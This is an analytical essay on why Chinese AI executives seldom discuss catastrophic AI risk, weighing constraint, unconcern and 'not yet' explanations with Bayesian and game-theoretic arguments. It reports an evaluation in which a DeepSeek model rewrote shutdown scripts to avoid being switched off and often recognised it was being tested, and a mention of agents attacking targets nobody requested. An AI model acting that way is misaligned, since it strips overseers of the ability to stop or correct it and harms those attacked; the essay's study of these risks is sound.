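# What Chinese AI executives' silence on catastrophic risk implies for policy

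## What Chinese AI executives leave unsaid, and the explanations offered

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. It excludes harms such as scams, job losses and banned content. The heads of several leading American AI companies often talk about this risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their Chinese counterparts seldom raise the subject, and observers disagree about why.

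The Chinese executives discussed here run six companies. DeepSeek, under Liang Wenfeng, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous abroad in early 2025 for strong models built cheaply. Moonshot AI, under Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, under Zhang Peng, is known abroad as Z.ai. These three are young firms that depend on AI to survive. Alibaba, whose chief executive is Eddie Wu, and Tencent are internet conglomerates with many businesses besides AI. Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips as well as models.

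One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest public record of which AI companies and leaders talk about catastrophe. The institute is an American nonprofit that has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, and about twice a year it has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies on safety. The indicator covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders communicate about catastrophic outcomes. It includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety frameworks, which other indicators cover.

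In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and its leaders "regularly and proactively communicate extreme risks", while DeepSeek and its leadership "do not discuss" them. The entry on DeepSeek also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to deal with the media without approval. By the winter edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff had begun to speak about these risks, but Liang had not. The latest edition, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports much the same about DeepSeek and has a single sentence on Alibaba, whose leaders "rarely engage with the subject publicly". By then, Amodei was putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. Zhipu is the partial exception among the Chinese companies, because Zhang has signed public warnings, although the company's own communications do not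 address the subject.

This evidence shows that a gap exists but is too thin to measure its size. The institute does not grade Moonshot, Tencent or Huawei. Its indicator also counts "societal-scale disruption" as an extreme outcome, so a DeepSeek researcher's gloomy remarks about jobs are listed as engagement. Those remarks would not qualify under the narrower definition of catastrophe, so DeepSeek is probably quieter about catastrophic risk than its entry suggests.

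Some AI executives outside China also avoid or dismiss the subject. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google's top leadership, unlike DeepMind's, does not discuss extreme risks, and that the head of the French company Mistral calls such warnings a distraction. Almost anyone looks reticent compared with Amodei. The difference that needs explaining is therefore more modest. Several American chief executives repeatedly warn of catastrophe in their own words, while among the Chinese firms in the index, only Zhipu's chief executive has come close.

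### Three different silences

People who say Chinese executives are "silent on AI safety" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The first is silence about extinction or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it. The institute's indicator is meant to measure this silence, but language makes it harder to observe. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the Washington think tank SCSP (2026), points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An executive who promises *anquan* may therefore be talking about runaway systems, data leaks or politically unacceptable chatbot answers.

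Chinese AI executives also say little about their firms' own safety work. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The index's reviewers described leaving the matter entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's questionnaire, but neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Zhipu returned it.

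A company may do safety work without publishing it. SCSP notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks (dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities) but does not release the results. A company may also share information with the state that it does not make public. Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, although those rules were written with information control in mind and are not directly related to catastrophic risk.

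Chinese AI executives are also silent about slowing down. Someone can believe in catastrophic risk for years without wanting a slowdown. Amodei, for example, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. American companies became open to slowing down only recently. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that all of these offers were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms.

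Because of that condition, the third silence has a practical effect that the other two lack. An American offer that depends on Chinese participation can't proceed until somebody in China responds to it. Zhang Peng is again a partial exception. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

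### The constraint, unconcern and "not yet" readings

On the constraint reading, executives are worried but stay quiet because speaking is politically or commercially dangerous. This is the only one of the three readings in which they hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private view, or staying silent about it, because of social or political pressure. On the unconcern reading, executives stay quiet because they think catastrophe is unlikely or unimportant. On the "not yet" reading, they accept the risk in principle but think their own models are too weak to pose it.

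Constraint and unconcern each cover several different situations. A constrained executive's situation depends on what is off limits, while an unconcerned executive may reject the danger or just consider it a low priority. These differences matter because different things would end the silence in each case.

| Reading | Variant | The executive's position | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
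| Constraint | Subject restricted | Worried, but cannot raise catastrophe at all | Official permission to discuss the topic |
| Constraint | Position restricted | Worried, and free to mention risk, but not to draw conclusions that contradict policy | A change in the official line |
| Constraint | Foreign audience restricted | Worried, and able to say so at home or to officials, but not to foreigners | A domestic or closed setting |
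| Unconcern | Disbelief | Thinks catastrophe very unlikely | Evidence or argument that changes the executive's mind |
| Unconcern | Low priority | Grants some risk, but puts other problems first | A higher price for ignoring it |
| "Not yet" | | Expects danger from stronger systems than the firm now has | More capable models, or an accident with one |

Low priority and "not yet" are the easiest explanations to confuse. An executive who holds the "not yet" view has a threshold in mind, however vague, and should start talking as the company's models approach it, whereas one who merely has other priorities could stay silent however advanced the models become.

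The reported order to DeepSeek does not fit neatly anywhere in the table. Because it restricts contact with the press on every subject, it is decent evidence that Liang is not free to speak, but it gives no indication of what he would say if he were.

All three explanations can be partly true at once, even of one person. An executive might sincerely think the company's current models are harmless, expect later ones to be dangerous, and also know it would be unwise to suggest in public that China should slow down. The explanation may also differ from one executive to another. The head of a start-up that depends on its next model and the head of a conglomerate with a large retail business have different things to lose, so we can infer little about Liang from Zhang's signature.

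Political pressure can keep executives from worrying about catastrophic risk, as well as from voicing their worries. SCSP argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is usually a regulatory violation, above all one involving politically sensitive content, because it can jeopardise future business. Distant catastrophe is hard to prioritise under those conditions. If that is right, an executive may give little thought to loss of control because the state has given the firm so much else to fear, and there is no suppressed opinion to reveal. So although it is easy to show that Chinese firms operate under heavy political pressure, this does not by itself establish the constraint reading.

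### How the Party-state holds power over private firms

The Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, has several ways to influence a private AI company. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a Party organ, oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. For a chatbot aimed at the Chinese public, these procedures work much like a licensing requirement. Under interim rules from 2023, providers must also remove unlawful output promptly, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident. Companies usually have an internal Party committee, which Chinese company law requires them to accommodate, and through it the Party can reach management without going through a regulator. The authorities don't need a law against talking about extinction, because officials who can delay a company's filing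 can make their preferences known informally.

Chinese executives remember what happened to Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. In October 2020 he told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's regulators were stifling innovation. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance, and over the following months regulators extended the campaign to ride-hailing, video games and private tutoring. Ma largely dropped out of public life.

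It is debatable how much of this Ma's speech caused. Officials cited financial risk and competition, and some had been uneasy about Ant well before he spoke. Whatever the cause, the order of events is enough to discourage other executives from saying something awkward. But Ma was talking about finance, and his offence, if it was one, was criticising regulators. His case is better evidence that certain positions are dangerous than that AI catastrophe is a forbidden subject.

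### September 2026

The silence became a pressing policy issue within about three weeks. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that American lab leaders were already urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of failing to behave responsibly. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the uproar from that post, which drew more than 170 million views.

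Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable swarm with the same faults could, Amodei feared, take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not ask for a halt. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and he proposed to get there in three steps:

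1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Only the last step depends on China. If one thinks a Chinese competitor would use the time to catch up, that step also determines how long the other two can last.

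Within hours Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Joining them would have been awkward for a Chinese executive, whatever he privately thought. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. An executive who endorsed the essay would have endorsed, or at least been associated with, a plan to hold back his own company. By 14 September Beijing had publicly rejected the plan, so agreeing with it would also have meant contradicting the government.

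In Washington, too, the argument turned to China almost immediately. President Trump described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge (Reuters, quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

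At the end of the month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Liang, Wu and Yang to ask whether they are building, or intend to build, systems that can improve themselves. He also asked about superintelligence, emergency "kill switches", model testing and international verification, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Chinese executives would find it harder to be candid in a reply to a member of an American congressional committee than in almost any other setting, and a failure to reply would be consistent with every explanation in the table above.

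Amodei returned to the subject in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation. By then the silence of Chinese executives bore on three policy questions:

1. Can the United States slow AI development if China does not?
2. What are talks with China worth, both the unofficial kind among experts and the official kind between governments?
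3. Should outsiders try to persuade Chinese companies, or the Party-state itself, to take catastrophic risk more seriously?

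## How much can be inferred from silence

Silence is evidence of what people think only if they would probably have spoken had they thought otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing its probability if one explanation is true by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither explanation.

Every number in the following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Say that, before looking at the record, we put the chance that a particular Chinese executive privately worries about catastrophic risk at 50%. Say also that unworried executives never raise the subject, and that 60% of worried ones would raise it if they could speak freely. We then learn that this executive has said nothing. A worried executive stays silent with probability 0.4 and an unworried one with probability 1, so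 the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(worried | silent) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If political pressure is so strong that only 5% of worried executives would speak, the ratio rises to 0.95 and the probability that a silent executive is worried rises to about 49%, almost the same as the initial 50%.

On these assumptions, no amount of constraint raises the figure above 50%. Silence under a strong constraint is nearly uninformative, so it can't be read as a sign of hidden worry. Anyone who argues that Chinese executives must be worried because they are afraid to speak is relying on a prior belief about what such people think. Silence under a strong constraint barely changes that belief. A prior of 20% falls to 19%, and a prior of 80% falls to 79%.

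The calculation ignores that some unworried executives publicly dismiss the danger, as the head of Mistral has done. If 30% of unworried executives would do so when free to, an executive who neither warns of the danger nor dismisses it has a 36% chance of being worried, up from 29%. The calculation also leaves out the "not yet" reading. Someone who expects danger only from much stronger models would be about as quiet as someone who expects none, so silence alone does not distinguish the two.

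### Ten silences with one cause

How strongly several executives' silence suggests that they are unworried depends on how likely a worried executive is to speak and whether each decides independently. Suppose ten executives are either all worried or all unworried, and each worried one decides independently whether to speak, with a 60% chance of doing so. The probability that ten worried executives all stay silent is then 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. Under those assumptions, ten silences would be very strong evidence that the executives are unworried.

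But Chinese executives answer to the same regulators and all saw what happened to Jack Ma. Suppose they follow a single cue, so that worried executives either all speak (60%) or all stay quiet (40%). If the executives are worried, the probability that ten are silent is then 40%, the same as for one. The estimated probability that they are worried goes back to 29%, and an eleventh silence wouldn't change it. Silence from a Chinese founder who had moved abroad, out of reach of the cue, would be stronger evidence than silence from another founder in Beijing.

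We do not know how strong the constraint is. If it is equally likely to be weak (60% of worried executives would speak) or strong (5% would), one silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.675 and lowers the chance of worry to 40%. Ten silences lower it to 23% if the executives all face the same unknown constraint and otherwise decide independently.

| Assumption about worried executives | Silences | Likelihood ratio | Chance of worry, starting from 50% |
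|---|---|---|---|
| 60% would speak | 1 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 5% would speak | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 60% or 5%, equally likely | 1 | 0.675 | 40% |
| 60% would speak, each deciding alone | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 60% chance that all speak, following one cue | 10 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 60% or 5%, equally likely and the same for all | 10 | 0.30 | 23% |

The 23% in the last row averages two very different situations. The chance that executives are worried is still 37% if the constraint is strong, but practically zero if it is weak. So once enough executives have been silent, the dispute over whether they are worried becomes a dispute over how strong the constraint is, which more silence will not resolve.

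### Preference falsification

Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification, set out in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, explains how a common opinion can look rare. People deciding what to say in public weigh the effect their words might have, the consequences for their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. One person's words seldom change the outcome, so reputation often determines what people say. Each person who keeps quiet also makes the opinion look less popular, which makes it riskier for everyone else to voice. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

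Kuran also argued that when people hide their opinions, they deprive others of information, so that over time fewer people hold those opinions. If that applies here, it is a second way constraint can produce unconcern. The head of a Chinese AI company who never hears a peer worry aloud about loss of control has less reason to start worrying.

Political scientists try to measure preference falsification with list experiments. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. Respondents in one group see a list of innocuous statements and report only how many they agree with. The other group does the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. No respondent reveals a view on any particular statement, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, the estimate is 60%.

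Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, published in 2019, and found support for the regime 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, against 50% to 70% in list experiments. But Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang argued in 2023 that people undercount longer lists whatever the extra item is, which would make respondents seem to hide their views more than they do.

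These results make it plausible that people rarely say what they think on topics as sensitive as support for the Party, but they don't show whether AI catastrophe is that sensitive. A list experiment also can't reveal what a handful of executives think, because it estimates the share of a group that holds a view without identifying who holds it, and it needs large groups. With 1,000 people in each half of the sample and a standard deviation of about one item in their answers, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. With six chief executives, three in each half, it would be about 80 points. A list experiment among several thousand engineers at Chinese AI companies would be more practical, but it would measure the workforce's views, not those of Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu.

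### Liang Wenfeng behind closed doors

The best evidence about any one executive comes from a leak. In May 2026 Liang spent three hours and 44 minutes with investors, and in July a transcript spread across Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it was authentic. The technology site Huxiu published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warning that software had transcribed and tidied it, that it did not distinguish between speakers, and that Huxiu had not checked it against a recording.

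The online account of Liang Wenfeng's closed-door remarks is probably genuine in substance. Li and Wen (2026) reported in China's National Business Daily, in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then suspended a new funding deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his remarks (Fortune, 2026), and his frustration is easier to understand if he made them.

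The transcript clearly shows that Liang's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Li and Wen report that he described progress in stages. Models learned to reason step by step, they are now learning to act as agents, and next they must learn continually. After that he expects a "singularity", at which a model researches and builds its own successor, with robots coming later. The restraint he discussed at length was commercial: giving models away, setting prices so that hardware pays for itself in ten months, and declining to fight for consumers.

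*The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, found that the risks of AGI "never come up" in the conversation. Automatic tidying might have removed a passing remark, but probably not a real discussion.

This silence is stronger evidence than Liang's public silence, because the meeting was private and he was evidently not guarding every word. According to ChinaTalk, he remarked that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which seems riskier to say than that advanced AI might be dangerous. He was also describing AI that builds its own successors, the development that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. But this was a fundraising meeting, and talk of disaster would not have helped. The round closed in June with $7 billion, according to Fortune.

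If a worried founder would have mentioned the danger in such a meeting half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Combined with Liang's public silence, which is almost no evidence under strong constraint, this lowers the chance that he is worried from 50% to about 32%. The transcript is moderate evidence against the constraint reading, but only for Liang. It is little help in telling whether he is unconcerned or thinks "not yet", since by his own account self-improving AI is still two steps away.

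### From unpublished tests to a published policy

For a long time the main sign of concern inside DeepSeek was a rumour that it had run frontier-risk tests without publishing them, which the South China Morning Post reported from unnamed sources in September 2025. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the tests' scope and timing were unknown. They also quote Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, on the reason for the secrecy. She says American companies publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money, whereas in China a model with a reputation for danger has trouble winning over regulators and investors.

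If Sun is right, the constraint is as much commercial as political. Testing by CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, has followed a similar pattern. It has found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The rumoured tests only slightly support the view that executives are silent because they are constrained, rather than because they dismiss catastrophic risk. A company that dismissed the risk would have little reason to test for it. But Chang and Hsiao describe the assessment as covering public safety and social stability, which Chinese regulators would expect a company to examine whether or not it took catastrophic risk seriously.

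Events in late 2026 made the rumour largely obsolete. In November DeepSeek allowed publication of an outside evaluation that it had paid for and could not veto, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But to avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

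On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk management policy. It names four main dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that by loss of control DeepSeek means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The policy applies mainly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company will sort each unreleased model into one of three tiers:

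- **L1:** weaker than the best open-weight model in the relevant area of risk. DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** as good as the best open-weight model or better, but short of the frontier. Release requires extra risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee.
- **L3:** at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek may release the weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

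Despite reported limits on its contact with the press, DeepSeek now discusses loss of control in a policy on its own website. This is strong evidence against the idea that executives are silent because the whole subject is off limits. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they dismiss the risk outright, because a chief executive who thought catastrophe a minor concern might approve such a policy without much thought. DeepSeek has customers abroad and regulators at home to satisfy, and SCSP notes that China's science ministry has jointly issued trial rules for ethics review.

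DeepSeek's policy best fits the "not yet" reading. According to Huxiu's summary of the leaked transcript, Liang said in May that DeepSeek's strongest future models would also be open. By December the company had attached conditions that tighten as its models approach the frontier. Concordia AI found the current model below the best open-weight and proprietary systems in all five areas it tested, so by DeepSeek's own standard the difficult decisions about open release are still to come.

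However, a weakness of the standard is that its tiers depend on what competitors have released, not on a fixed level of danger. If a rival released a dangerous open-weight model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would count as L1. DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for top-tier models, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so outsiders might still not know the results that matter most.

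### Chen Deli and Eric Xu in public

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, made the company's gloomiest public remarks at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its effect on society. According to *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity*, he expected AI to threaten jobs within 5 to 10 years and take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20, when technology companies would have to act as a "defender".

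These remarks do little to show which reading is right. Someone who worried only about jobs would talk about jobs, but someone who privately feared loss of control might do the same because the topic was safer. The Chinese government organised the conference, and Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* described the speech as sounding like the party line. Chen's long time horizons are at most slight evidence for "not yet". The speech does show that a DeepSeek employee could express pessimism about AI in front of officials, provided it concerned AI's effects on society.

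Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came much closer to discussing catastrophic risk. He told reporters in Shanghai in September 2026 that American labs may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot, because the American labs have far more computing power and therefore stronger models. Xu concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks as well, and added that development and risk management had to be balanced. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) collects the remarks from Reuters and other outlets.

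Xu is stating the "not yet" view directly, but his advice is odd, because hurrying towards a real danger is a risky way to learn about it. His answer was also convenient. Huawei sells AI chips, and Beijing had publicly rejected Amodei's plan only days before, so an unconcerned or a frightened executive could have said the same thing. If all three readings start out equally likely, and someone who sincerely thinks "not yet" is twice as likely to talk this way as someone who holds either of the other views, the chance that Xu holds the "not yet" view rises from 33% to 50%.

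Xu's premise is only partly right. Chinese labs probably do see fewer warning signs than American labs, but they see some. Chang and Hsiao report that researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had already warned, in work that covered two DeepSeek models, that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. The shutdown tests are another example. Any Chinese executive who asks can therefore learn about some of the warning signs that American labs describe.

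Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, holds a similar view to Xu's but has no commercial interest in selling chips. Stan quotes Qian telling the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. That makes it more credible that Chinese developers could sincerely believe "not yet". However, this is an outside expert's judgement and does not replace testimony from the executives.

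Qian has pointed to another reason they might be calm. In an essay that Thompson (2026) quotes in *How China Thinks About AI*, Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to think human-level AI will need interaction with the physical world, while many in Silicon Valley expect a rapid, software-driven explosion. People who expect slow progress have less reason to raise the alarm now. But this doesn't describe Liang very well, because his staircase puts self-improving software before robots.

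Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gave Thompson a different explanation. He thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. An executive who thinks this way may accept that the danger is real but give it low priority because addressing it seems like someone else's job.

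### Control without consent

The broadest case for the constraint reading comes from Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. Wang is mainly interested in why the Chinese public resists AI so little. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. Wang's answer is "control, not consent", and the argument runs roughly as follows:

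1. The Party-state treats AI as a strategic technology and censors accounts that run against its aims.
2. It has dismantled the independent groups, unions and legal organisations that could turn private concern into public pressure.
3. It has taught entrepreneurs what happens to those who seem too independent.
4. So the absence of open resistance, including from executives, is not good evidence that people agree.

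The first three premises are well supported. Censors have removed articles warning that China might become an isolated "AI island". When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and a proposed national cyber identification system, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. More recently, they barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta was trying to buy, from leaving the country, and eventually blocked the deal.

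The conclusion also follows, but it is modest. If Wang is right, worried executives seldom speak, so their silence is about as likely as that of executives who aren't worried. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and silence should barely change our prior. The argument gives no independent reason to think the executives are worried. Wang's examples also concern surveillance, state policy and corporate independence, and none involves anyone punished for saying that AI might escape human control. Wang acknowledges that people in China can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they frame the problem as one of responsible governance.

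Official Chinese documents themselves discuss loss of control, which is the biggest problem for the view that executives are silent because they are constrained. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. A topic in a regulator's own framework is not forbidden, and an executive could raise it by quoting the government. Executives who still rarely raise it seem less afraid and more uninterested than that view implies.

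Defenders of the reading can reply that executives can safely discuss catastrophic risk but can't safely endorse a slowdown. An executive may say that AI must remain under human control, because Xi Jinping says so. Endorsing a foreign call to slow down is riskier, because the foreign ministry has dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", as SCSP reports. This reply fits the recent record quite well. DeepSeek has published a policy on loss of control that proposes no slowdown, and Xu acknowledged the risk while recommending more speed. But accepting the reply means giving up the stronger claim that executives can't mention catastrophe at all. It also doesn't show that any of them secretly want to slow down, since people who think "not yet" would behave the same way.

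Zhang Peng signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so at least one Chinese chief executive judged it safe to back a restriction that foreigners had proposed. But he signed eleven months before Beijing publicly rejected Amodei's plan, and backing such a restriction may no longer be safe. Since that rejection, executives have had good reason to avoid endorsing a slowdown, whether they are worried, unconcerned or think "not yet". Their silence on a slowdown, including the lack of a reply to Ro Khanna's letter, is therefore almost no evidence of which of these views they hold.

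## The argument that America cannot slow down because China will not

American officials who oppose slowing AI down usually give China as the reason. Thompson, who often hears the argument from people discussing AI safety, breaks it into four steps:

1. America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
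4. Therefore America can't slow down.

The conclusion that America cannot slow down follows if American restraint depends on Chinese restraint and China won't show any. The opening claim, that racing is dangerous, doesn't support this conclusion but explains why it is troubling, since people who see no danger in racing have no need to ask whether they can stop.

American companies can work more slowly, and Anthropic has already announced a small delay. The defensible version of the argument is therefore that America would be worse off slowing alone than racing alongside China. Whether that is true depends on how much America slows, for how long, and how far ahead it is when it starts.

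### Who makes the argument and who resists it

House Speaker Mike Johnson comes closest to making the whole argument. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he warned on CNN on 13 September 2026 that "China will overlap us" if the government began regulating AI development. Two days later he said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". But Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American labs would shrink the lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

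Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the stakes highest, saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). About a week later he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, so he apparently thinks it is possible to talk to China.

President Trump wrote that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and told a conference audience by phone that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that he also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Trump wants to race, but he doesn't need the four-step argument because he rejects its first step.

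The argument's opponents dispute different parts of it. Sam Altman disputes that China won't slow down. He asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown, and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Dario Amodei used to make much the same argument, and once wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he now thinks America can slow down somewhat. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" for his plan would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow.

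Other critics say the relevant race is between companies, not countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and citing the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) likewise describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) names OpenAI as Anthropic's main competitor.

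Part of this criticism is now out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke relied on evidence from 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI, and Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks make that claim hard to defend for DeepSeek. But the point about American companies holds even if China is racing too. If Anthropic and OpenAI push each other to go faster than they need to stay ahead of China, the US government could remove that extra speed without asking the Chinese government for anything.

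### A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. America's payoff comes first in each cell.

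**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that if China slows, America gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4 by both slowing.

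**Assurance game**

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing alone now pays 3. America still wants to race if China races, but it would rather slow if China slows. Let *p* be the chance that China matches American restraint. Slowing is worth 4*p* to America on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better when:

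4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

So America should slow down only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to slow down too. This assumes the two countries choose at the same time. If China instead watched America and raced whenever America did, racing would be worth exactly 2 for America, and the threshold would drop to one-half.

For simultaneous choices in an assurance game, the general formula is:

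threshold = (both race − slow alone) / [(both race − slow alone) + (both slow − race alone)]

In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when mutual restraint brings larger gains, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, being exploited does less harm, and mutual hostility does more harm. The first three changes increase the gain from joint restraint or reduce the loss from misplaced trust, and the fourth makes racing a worse fallback, so all four lower the threshold. Jervis also gave a separate route to cooperation, which is to raise each side's expectation that the other will cooperate (*p* in the formula).

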